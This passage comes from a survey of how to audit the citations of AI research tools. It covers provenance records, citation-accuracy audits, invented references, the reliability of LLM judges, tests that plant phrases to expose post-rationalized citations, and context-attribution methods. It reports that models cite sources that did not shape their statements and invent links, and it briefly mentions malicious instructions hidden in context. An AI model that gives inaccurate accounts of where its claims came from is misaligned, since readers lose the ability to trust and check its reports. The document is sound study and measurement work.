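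In this example, anyone can see that the claim is wrong by comparing it with the logged costs, without knowing how the system reasoned. Explaining why the system presented higher accuracy as efficiency requires evidence that the log doesn't contain.

As a remedy, Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that connects each claim to its sources through explicit reasoning steps, with links for support and contradiction and a number for the strength of the support. They also propose four measures of how well a report can stand up to an audit:

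- Provenance coverage is the fraction of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the fraction of citations whose source really implies the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the fraction of conflicts among the sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

This position paper illustrates the measures with a small worked example but does not test them on a working system. The measures would make reports easier to check, but the graph would be weaker as an account of how the system reached its claims, because its reasoning steps would still be text that a language model wrote. Unless someone tested those steps, they would be only declared links. Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the system retrieved, so a system that searched only for favourable papers might have none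 to disclose.

### Whether the record is intact

Even a complete trace is of limited use to an outsider if its holder can change it unnoticed. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system merely logs from traces protected against later changes, which may be tamper-evident or attested. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing one entry then changes its hash and every later one. Someone who holds the whole log could recompute the hashes after changing an entry, so an outside party needs to keep a copy of a recent hash. An attested trace comes with a signed statement from secure hardware or an independent party about what produced it.

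None of the agent systems in the survey's comparison is reported to have either kind of protection. They may still have it, but readers have to trust whoever holds the traces. Anthropic both ran the agents and is a party to the dispute over its enzyme discovery, so its logs would be more convincing to a sceptic if an outside party could vouch for them. Such protection doesn't make a record complete, since even a perfect chain of fingerprints would not reveal any failed downloads that the runtime never logged.

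The sources need to be preserved too, because web pages change and disappear. A reader who follows a cited web address sees the current page, which may differ from the text that the system received. A public web archive may have a copy, but possibly from another day, and some sites serve different text to different visitors. It is safest for the tool to save a snapshot of each page when it fetches it, with the time, the final address after any redirects, and the extracted text that it passed to the model. If storage or copyright rules out full copies, the tool can keep a fingerprint of each page, which can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical but can't be used to recover a lost page.

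The graph that Rasheed and colleagues propose records an address, an excerpt and a timestamp for each source. The excerpt shows what text the model was given, but it may not be enough to judge the claim, because the sentence that limits the result to one group of patients could be elsewhere on the page. A complete snapshot would include that sentence, but Wang and colleagues note that detailed records increase storage costs and expose more private information, which matters when a research tool works with patient files or unpublished drafts.

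### Who can see which part of the record

How much of the trace an investigator can obtain depends on who operates each part of the product. The table shows what each party can obtain in a common arrangement, where an organisation builds a research tool, runs its own search component, and sends prompts to a model hosted by another company. Products differ in how much they pass on, and providers change this over time, so an investigator should consult the provider's documentation for the date of the run.

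| Part of the record | User | Deploying organisation | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text and citations | Yes | Yes | Yes, as model output |
| Search queries | If the interface displays them | Yes | Yes, if its model wrote them |
| Results below the cut-off | If the interface displays them | If its search component saves them | Only if they appear in a prompt |
| Failed downloads | If the tool reports them | If its software logs errors | Only if the error appears in a prompt |
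| Passages in the context | If the interface displays them | Yes | Yes, for as long as it keeps requests |
| The organisation's instructions to the model | If the organisation discloses them | Yes | Yes, for as long as it keeps requests |
| Chain of thought | What the organisation passes on | What the provider returns, which may be a summary or nothing | Yes |
| Weights and internal computation | No, unless the weights are public | No, unless the weights are public | Yes |
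| Training data | Only what the provider publishes | Only what the provider publishes | Yes, if it kept records |

When the model provider also runs the search as part of its service, the deploying organisation receives only the queries and results that the provider chooses to return. A user who wants to know why the paper on untreated patients is missing from a report may then need an answer from the provider, which they don't deal with directly.

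## Checking whether cited sources exist and support the claim

A user who can't obtain any of the trace can still check a report's citations.

### The check step by step

The checker begins by splitting the report into claims. "The treatment cut relapses by 40% and caused few side effects" contains two claims, and a source may support only one of them. Splitting can also drop a qualifier. If the report says "In adults, the treatment cut relapses by 40%", a claim without "in adults" is broader than the one the report made.

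Introductory remarks and common knowledge don't need a citation. The report's own conclusions are harder to classify. The 40% figure, for example, may be a calculation from two counts that the report has already cited, but excusing such conclusions for that reason would exempt some of the claims that most need checking.

The checker then matches citations to claims. A citation at the end of a paragraph may apply to the last sentence or to the whole paragraph, and reports rarely make clear which. Next, the checker opens the source, preferably in the version the system received, and looks for the relevant passage.

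The last step is to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues (2023) defined a standard for this, "attributable to identified sources", which a claim meets if it remains true with "according to this source" in front of it. Gao and colleagues released ALCE the same year. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes it as the first end-to-end benchmark for citations within generated text. On one of ALCE's question sets, even the best models lacked complete citation support half the time.

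### Citation recall and precision

Among claims that need a citation, citation recall is the share that are fully supported by the citations given. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this support. In a common version, a citation counts towards precision if it supports the claim by itself, or if the claim's citations support it together but would not without this one.

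Suppose the tool's report on the treatment has five sentences that all need citations. Source A is the paper on untreated patients, B is the paper on treated patients, C is a press release and D is a news page. None mentions the price of the treatment, and only B mentions side effects.

| Sentence | Citations | Do they fully support it? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 200 untreated patients, 40 relapsed. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
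| Of 200 treated patients, 24 relapsed. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The treatment cut relapses by 40%. | B | No | 0 of 1 |
| It is cheaper than the standard drug. | None | No | None |
| Side effects were mild. | B, C, D | Yes, because of B | 1 of 3 |

Citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60%. Three of the six citations help, so precision is 50%.

The 40% sentence fails because B gives the relapse rate among treated patients (12%) but nothing to compare it with. Citing A as well supplies the other rate (20%), and a fall from 20% to 12% is a 40% reduction, leaving aside whether the two groups of patients are comparable. Recall then rises to 4/5 (80%) and precision to 5/7 (71%).

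Many audits instead score each citation separately. Neither A nor B supports the 40% figure alone, so the added citation counts as another failure. The share of good citations falls from 3/6 (50%) to 3/7 (43%), even though the same correction improves the report by the other measure.

### What audits of research tools have found

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine configurations of public search and research tools, with results as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were on matters of public debate, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had contributed the other 135. Software splits each answer into statements and fills in two grids, both with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix, C, has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The factual-support matrix, S, has a 1 wherever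 a source supports a statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. Multiplying the grids cell by cell and adding up the results gives the number of accurate citations, and two of the measures follow from it:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7. The answer could have made ten accurate citations to its sources, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Thoroughness differs from recall because an answer can back every claim with one good citation and still lose points for supporting sources it left out.

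The other six measures track one-sided answers, overconfident answers, the share of statements relevant to the question, listed sources that the answer never cites, relevant statements that no listed source supports, and how many of the listed sources the answer needs to cover its supported statements. The table gives three of the eight measures for the deep research tools and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

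| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

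Rasheed and colleagues took a range of 40–80% from this audit. The lower end is doubtful because it seems to rest on the figure for Gemini, which is 50.3% in the audit's table but 40.3% in its text.

The YouChat row shows why citation accuracy is not enough. Most of YouChat's citations are accurate, but three quarters of its relevant statements have no support in any listed source, and a reader who checked only the citations would miss this. Perplexity's figures are harder to explain. Its answers average 30 statements and about six citations, and 58% of those citations are accurate, but almost none of the relevant statements have support. Most of the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant to the question. This is odd enough that the exact percentages deserve some caution.

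Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave the models web search, asked for cited reports, and put every citation through three checks. Link Works checks whether the address returns a readable page. Relevant Content checks whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. Fact Check checks whether the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. An LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim) does the last two checks.

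The 11 commercial models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 Mini and Codex), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) and Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). At least 94% of their links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but Fact Check scores ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. The three open models, OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large, often failed to produce a cited report.

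The paper describes 130 research questions, but its main results may be based on fewer. Every model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30, and some rates, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls that two models could make. As the number rose from 2 to 150, the Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while almost all the links remained valid and relevant. They attribute the drop to information overload. The scores may instead have fallen because a model with more sources writes more sentences that combine them. Their software checks each citation separately, so it would fail both citations for the 40% figure even if the model had combined the papers correctly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

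Their rule for matching citations to claims also affects the scores. If a passage ends with a citation, the software applies that citation to all the uncited sentences before it. In the five-sentence report, it would apply the three citations from the sentence about side effects to the sentence about price, and none of them would support that sentence. The share of good citations would fall from 3/6 to 3/9, although the report is the same.

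### Links that never existed

A checker needs to know that a source exists before asking whether it supports a claim. Rao and colleagues tested this for web addresses. They call an address non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They class a non-resolving address as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, has a copy from any date, since this means the page once existed, and as hallucinated if the archive has no copy.

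They applied this to ten models' existing answers to 100 research questions. Two of the models were deep research agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The other eight were models with web search: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the search previews of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The ten models' answers contain 23,269 URLs. (The figure in the paper's abstract, 53,090, appears to be the total for all 23 systems in the dataset.) Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each model's URLs did not resolve, and between 3.0% and 13.3% neither resolved nor had an archived copy.

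The two agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight search models. This difference reflects Gemini's agent more than agents in general. That agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses and had the highest rate of all, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the search models.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out addresses that block automated visitors. But the true rates could also be somewhat lower than reported, because a real page that has gone offline and was never archived counts as hallucinated. They acknowledge this in a footnote.

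In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered expert questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 URLs they cited did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) developed to verify the sources in medical answers, gave more favourable results for search. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, models without web access produced valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time, whereas models with retrieval invented none. The wider test by Rao and colleagues suggests that this doesn't hold for all tools and subjects. A tool can prevent invented addresses by letting the model cite only pages it has fetched, but some products evidently let the model write the address itself.

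A stale address is weak evidence that a page came from a search, because search indexes can list pages that have since gone offline. The model may also have learned the address in training, when the page was still online. In four OpenAI search models, none of the addresses that failed to resolve had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with the addresses not coming from retrieval, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

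When a cited source does not exist, an investigator can still ask where the text of the reference came from. The model may have composed it or copied it from the bibliography of a real document in its context, and a good trace can help distinguish the two. In either case, the reference provides no evidence for the claim.

Comparing citations from several models can help filter out invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 citations from ten models. Only 16.5% of all the citations were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models agreed on. Such agreement probably favours famous papers, and it shows only that a paper exists.

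### Invented references in published papers

Research tools search the published literature, so they can also pick up references that someone else's model invented. Two audits from 2026 tried to count these references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published one as a letter in The Lancet, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints its opening. Topaz's team scanned 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Of 125.6 million references, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

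The software looked up the record for each identifier and compared its title with the title in the reference. A language model then screened the mismatches to remove abbreviated titles and similar slips. The software searched four large databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of them. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

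The preprint *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. The researchers examined 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar, and recorded the share they could not match. A few references had failed to match even before language models were widely used, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers took that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

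The preprint covers more archives than the letter, but this explains only part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated in August 2025. Their sample averages about 51 references per paper, which implies roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit gives about 51 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 27 for the same archive at nearly the same time.

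The requirement for an identifier probably explains much of this. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it had another paper's identifier. The excluded 23% was mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index, but it would also include the most completely invented references. The Lancet team also aimed to confirm each case. Three reviewers did a masked check of 500 entries and confirmed 91% of the software's fabrication verdicts, but they did not measure how many fabrications the software had missed.

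Zhao and colleagues' method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones. It also counts references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, such as databases lagging behind recent publications, though the search in Google Scholar should reduce this problem. The method could also miss invented references that have spread widely enough, because it accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. The total for 2025 assumes that trends in the data up to August continued to the end of the year, and nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from scaling up the PubMed Central sample.

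The Lancet figure is best read as a count of fairly secure cases, and the preprint's as a less certain estimate of the total. Both show the problem growing quickly from mid-2024. It also affects other fields. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), Topaz's team later found 1,135 fabricated references in 619 of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing.

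Most invented references remain after a preprint is published in a journal. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, listed only because other papers cite them. Searching for the title alone may therefore make an invented paper look real, so opening the paper itself is safer.

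Mohammad Hosseini, a research-integrity scholar at Northwestern University, called such audits "low-hanging fruit" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). He sees references that exist but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete as the bigger problem. The results from Onweller and colleagues fit his view, since nearly all the links worked but a large share of the claims failed the Fact Check.

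### How reliable the judge is

Audits of this size depend on LLM judges. DeepTRACE alone needed about 80,000 judgments about whether a source supported a claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people make 100 of these judgments by hand. The correlation between their labels and the judge's was 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. For yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.62 means the people and the judge agree on 81 cases out of 100, if each labels half the cases "supported".

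Suppose the people are always right and the judge misjudges 19% of good citations and 19% of bad ones. A tool whose citations are 95% accurate would then score 78%, and one whose citations are 40% accurate would score 44%. Such errors move scores towards 50%, so some of the gap between GPT-5 Deep Research's 79.1% and a perfect score may be due to the judge's errors.

The effect on a single citation is more serious. Out of 1,000 citations of which 800 are good, the same judge would accept 648 good ones and 38 bad ones, and reject 152 good ones and 162 bad ones. About 94% of the accepted citations would be good, but so would almost half of the rejected ones. Someone explaining one conclusion should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to open the source.

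Other evidence on judges is mixed. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 judgments by hand to calibrate their judge but give no agreement figure. The choice of judge can evidently matter a great deal. Rao and colleagues report that CiteEval, an automatic metric, correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of citation quality, compared with 0.22 for an older method using models trained to detect whether one text implies another.

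Judges can also be biased. Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that language models may favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or their own output. DeepTRACE's automated steps used GPT-5 by default, and GPT-5 Deep Research performed best. Favouritism could have contributed to this result, although GPT-5 with ordinary web search had the lowest citation accuracy in the table. Repeating the audit with a judge from another company would be a simple way to check.

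Partial support is hard for both people and models to judge. If a source reports a 40% reduction after six months and the claim leaves out the six months, one careful reader might accept the citation and another might reject it, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show why. The Fact Check judge accepts facts that the source supports or is "consistent" with, but consistency is a weaker standard. A paper that covers only treated patients is consistent with a 40% reduction and also with no reduction. Onweller and colleagues mention a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed how models ranked. A checker can avoid some of this ambiguity by recording which parts of a claim the source supports and which it leaves open.

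The audits also differ in how they treat paywalled sources. DeepTRACE drops sources that its software can't read, about 15% of addresses, so a statement that relies on one may appear unsupported. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. Rao and colleagues don't count pages that refuse automated access as failures. This is reasonable, because when they opened a sample of 383 such pages in a real browser, all but 0.3% were either live or behind a barrier on a working site. Many of these pages belonged to academic publishers, so automated checks are weakest on sources that medical claims often depend on.

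### Correct citations that a tool adds later

Rao and colleagues built a tool, urlhealth, that lets a model test its own links and replace the broken ones. In a trial with 435 questions, the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn. Suppose it had written the 40% sentence with a dead link, then found a review that reports the same reduction and cited that instead. The new citation would be correct, and both recall and precision would improve. But if Gemini first saw the review while fixing the link, the review can't have influenced the sentence, which was already written. The review would show that the claim can be justified, but the origin of the 40% would be no clearer.

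This would be post-rationalization in Wallat and colleagues' sense, and comparing the report with its sources cannot detect it, however careful the reader is.

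## Testing which passages the model used

Testing a passage's influence by changing the model's context is simplest when the model writes in a single step from a known set of passages. In a whole agent run, removing a source can also change later searches.

### Conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues' full definition of a faithful citation requires that the cited document supports the statement, had a causal effect on it, and was retrieved by the system. They acknowledge that it is difficult to devise a single test that would be sufficient for the causal condition.

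Two minimum requirements have been proposed for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

In the relapse case, an investigator could change the 24 relapses among treated patients to 30. If the model then writes "25%", it almost certainly used the count, because a fall from 40 to 30 is 25%. If it still writes "40%", it may not have used the paper either time, or it may have used the paper the first time and another page the second time.

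### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the requirement about irrelevant text on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They then ran the model again and counted how often it cited the altered document for that phrase.

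When the phrase was planted in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for documents that the model had rated relevant but never cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as post-rationalized, because a stray phrase is no reason to cite a document. They also say the result shows that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured only how often a citation follows a planted phrase. The original citation may still have been faithful.

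Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

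Editing a context might move citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control run that left the words out:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage, with planting) − P(cites the passage, without planting)

Their main measure uses retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim. The control rate for this measure is zero by construction. Without the planted words, the context is identical to the original, and the software always picks the most probable next token, so the model repeats its original answer.

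The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the answer cited. It did so in 58 of 69 cases (84%) after planting, so this figure doesn't show that planting caused the citations. Counting only citations for the planted claim gives 9 of 69 after planting and none in the control.

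The table shows how planting affects the main measure. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

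Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but over all three the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. The much lower rate on RAGTruth may be due to the type of text or to its longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell.

### Training for correct answers

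Other groups trained the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same base model. The training rewarded correct final answers, and R-Search's also rewarded steps in its searches, but none of the agents was rewarded for citing the passage it had used. Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement in any of them, and R-Search was significantly worse than the base model on RAGTruth, by 3 percentage points.

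The samples were large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. The test would therefore probably have detected a halving of the 14.0% rate on Natural Questions, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement wasn't possible. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages, so the result may not hold when agents choose what to read.

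*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a training method, CRAFT, that rewards valid citations and reasoning that an LLM judge considers faithful to the sources. A judge that only compares texts can assess whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether it influenced the model's answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows a planted phrase. This targets the model's behaviour more directly, but the model might learn to ignore stray phrases without becoming more likely to cite the passages it used.

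### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures come from Natural Questions, with a phrase planted in a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited. The two studies counted differently, so we can't conclude that Command R+ post-rationalizes four times as often as Qwen. Wallat and colleagues included only the reruns in which the model repeated the original phrase, which were 63–70% of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan included every claim. If none of the excluded reruns would have counted as a planted citation, the rate across all of Wallat and colleagues' reruns would be 36–40% instead of 57%.

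Other differences could explain the remaining gap. Command R+ can attach several documents to one phrase, so it can add the altered document and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could only be cited in place of the original. Cohere's prompt template also has the model predict which documents to cite before it writes the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also used different planted phrases and a model about a fifteenth the size of Command R+. The results for random documents are close, at 12% and 10.8%, but with so many differences that may be a coincidence.

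### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger example, the model gave the same answer before and after the words were planted, so those words can't have produced the original answer. The moved citation shows only that matching words can change which passage the model cites. The original citation might have met all of Wallat and colleagues' conditions if the passage about Ledger affected the answer.

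A citation that stays in place doesn't establish faithfulness either. A model could answer "Heath Ledger" from its training, then compare the passages by meaning and always cite the one that supports the answer. It would pass the planting test without having used the passage to produce the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out that their prompt tells the model to answer only from the numbered passages. The planted phrase puts words from the claim in the altered passage, so citing that passage could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explains the citation. They always put the phrase at the end of the passage, so its position may have contributed to the effect.

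*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the same definition of faithfulness but studies how citations arise inside the model. To learn what produced the answer, rather than the citation, an investigator can remove passages from the context and measure how the answer's probability changes.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for the problem of finding the parts of the context that led a model to generate a particular statement. The ContextCite method works on a finished answer.

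1. Divide the context into d parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random patterns v = (v₁, …, v_d), where each entry is 1 (keep the part) or 0 (remove it) with equal probability.
3. For each pattern, remove the parts marked 0 and record the probability of the original statement, f(v) = P(statement | remaining context, question, answer so far).
4. Convert each probability to a logit, g(v) = ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
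5. Fit the linear model ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d by choosing the values of b and w that minimise Σ (g(v) − ĝ(v))² + λ Σ |w_j|.
6. Use each weight w_j as the influence score of part j.

In step 3, the software feeds the model the original text instead of having it write a new answer, and records the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a statement gives the probability of the statement. The investigator can choose any stretch of the text as the statement, such as "40%" alone.

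The term with λ is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, a technique called LASSO. LASSO suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number needed grows in proportion to k × ln(d), where k is the number of parts that matter and d is the total number of parts, so doubling the length of the context adds little.

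A weight of 2.2 means including the part multiplies the odds of the statement by about 9. A negative weight means including the part makes the statement less likely. For example, a trial that found no difference between treatments might have a negative weight for the statement "The treatment cut relapses by 40%".

### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate influence scores in two ways. The top-k drop measures the effect of removing the k highest-scoring parts:

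top-k drop = ln P(statement | full context) − ln P(statement | context without the top k parts)

If removing the top part reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the log probability drops by ln 9, or about 2.2. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses new random removals. For each one, the sum of the remaining parts' scores is the prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

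The ContextCite paper tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tested, including gradients, similarity of meaning, average attention, and removing sentences one at a time. Average attention came close for Llama but did badly for Phi.

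In another experiment, ContextCite ranked malicious instructions hidden in the context as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B was also better at spotting its own wrong answers when it saw only the sentences ContextCite scored highest instead of the whole context.

ContextCite defines a passage's influence as the effect of removing it, and both evaluation measures use the same definition. Good results therefore show that the scores predict the effects of removal well, but not that the model "used" a passage in any further sense.

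### Cheaper methods and longer contexts

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computing as the original answer, although scoring further sentences of the same answer adds very little. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method called AT2 that needs less computing. It uses attention weights, which determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and these heads behave differently. For a sentence about a footballer's field goals, one head in Phi-3.5-mini gave high weights to the distances in the source text, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

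AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

score of part s = Σ θ_h × a_h(s)

Here a_h(s) is the attention from head h to part s while the model generates the statement, and θ_h is that head's learned coefficient. To train the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples and adjusted θ until the scores predicted the ablations' effects. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 answers. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass.

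On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with many ablations. It did almost as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task itself. But AT2 needs access to the model's attention weights, and because it learns from ablations, it has the same problems they do.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer model evaluations than removing every token in turn. It gives each token a suppression level from 0 (present) to 1 (suppressed). A single backward pass shows how the output responds to a small change in each level. The method estimates the rest of the effect from random combinations of levels, and runs exact removals for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations grows as √ln(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the length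 of the prompt.

The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning the more complex interactions between tokens shrink quickly enough. Each evaluation also takes more compute than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, which is far smaller than the models commercial research tools use.

Two earlier methods handle long contexts differently. *TracLLM* (2025) speeds up existing attribution methods with a guided search through the context, and *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights. One purpose of both is to find the text responsible for an output after someone has planted malicious instructions or false information.

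### When either of two passages is enough

All removal tests have difficulty with an overdetermined answer, one with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a journal abstract (A) and a press release (B) both report a 40% reduction. The model gives "40%" a probability of 0.9 with either or both in the context, and 0.1 with neither. The right-hand column shows a different situation, in which the model needs both passages because each has only one of the counts.

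| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop when only A is removed | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average effect of adding A | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If passages A and B are each enough to support the model's conclusion, removing only one of them changes nothing. An investigator who removes one passage at a time will find no effect for either and may conclude that the model ignored both. Those measurements are correct, but they show only that the model could reach the same conclusion without one passage while it still had the other.

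Adding A to an empty context raises the probability by 0.8, and adding it when B is already there raises it by 0. A's credit is the average of the two, 0.4. B gets the same, so together they account for the full rise of 0.8. But no single removal changes the probability by 0.4, so the figure is a share of credit rather than the result of an experiment.

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages a passage's added effect over every order in which the passages could enter the context. For d passages, with P(S) as the probability of the statement given the set S, the value of passage i is:

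φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( P(S with i) − P(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ probabilities, or more than a million for 20 passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) approximates the values with about ten model calls per document, or about 200 for 20 passages. The paper describes its assumption that documents are independent as unrealistic, since documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

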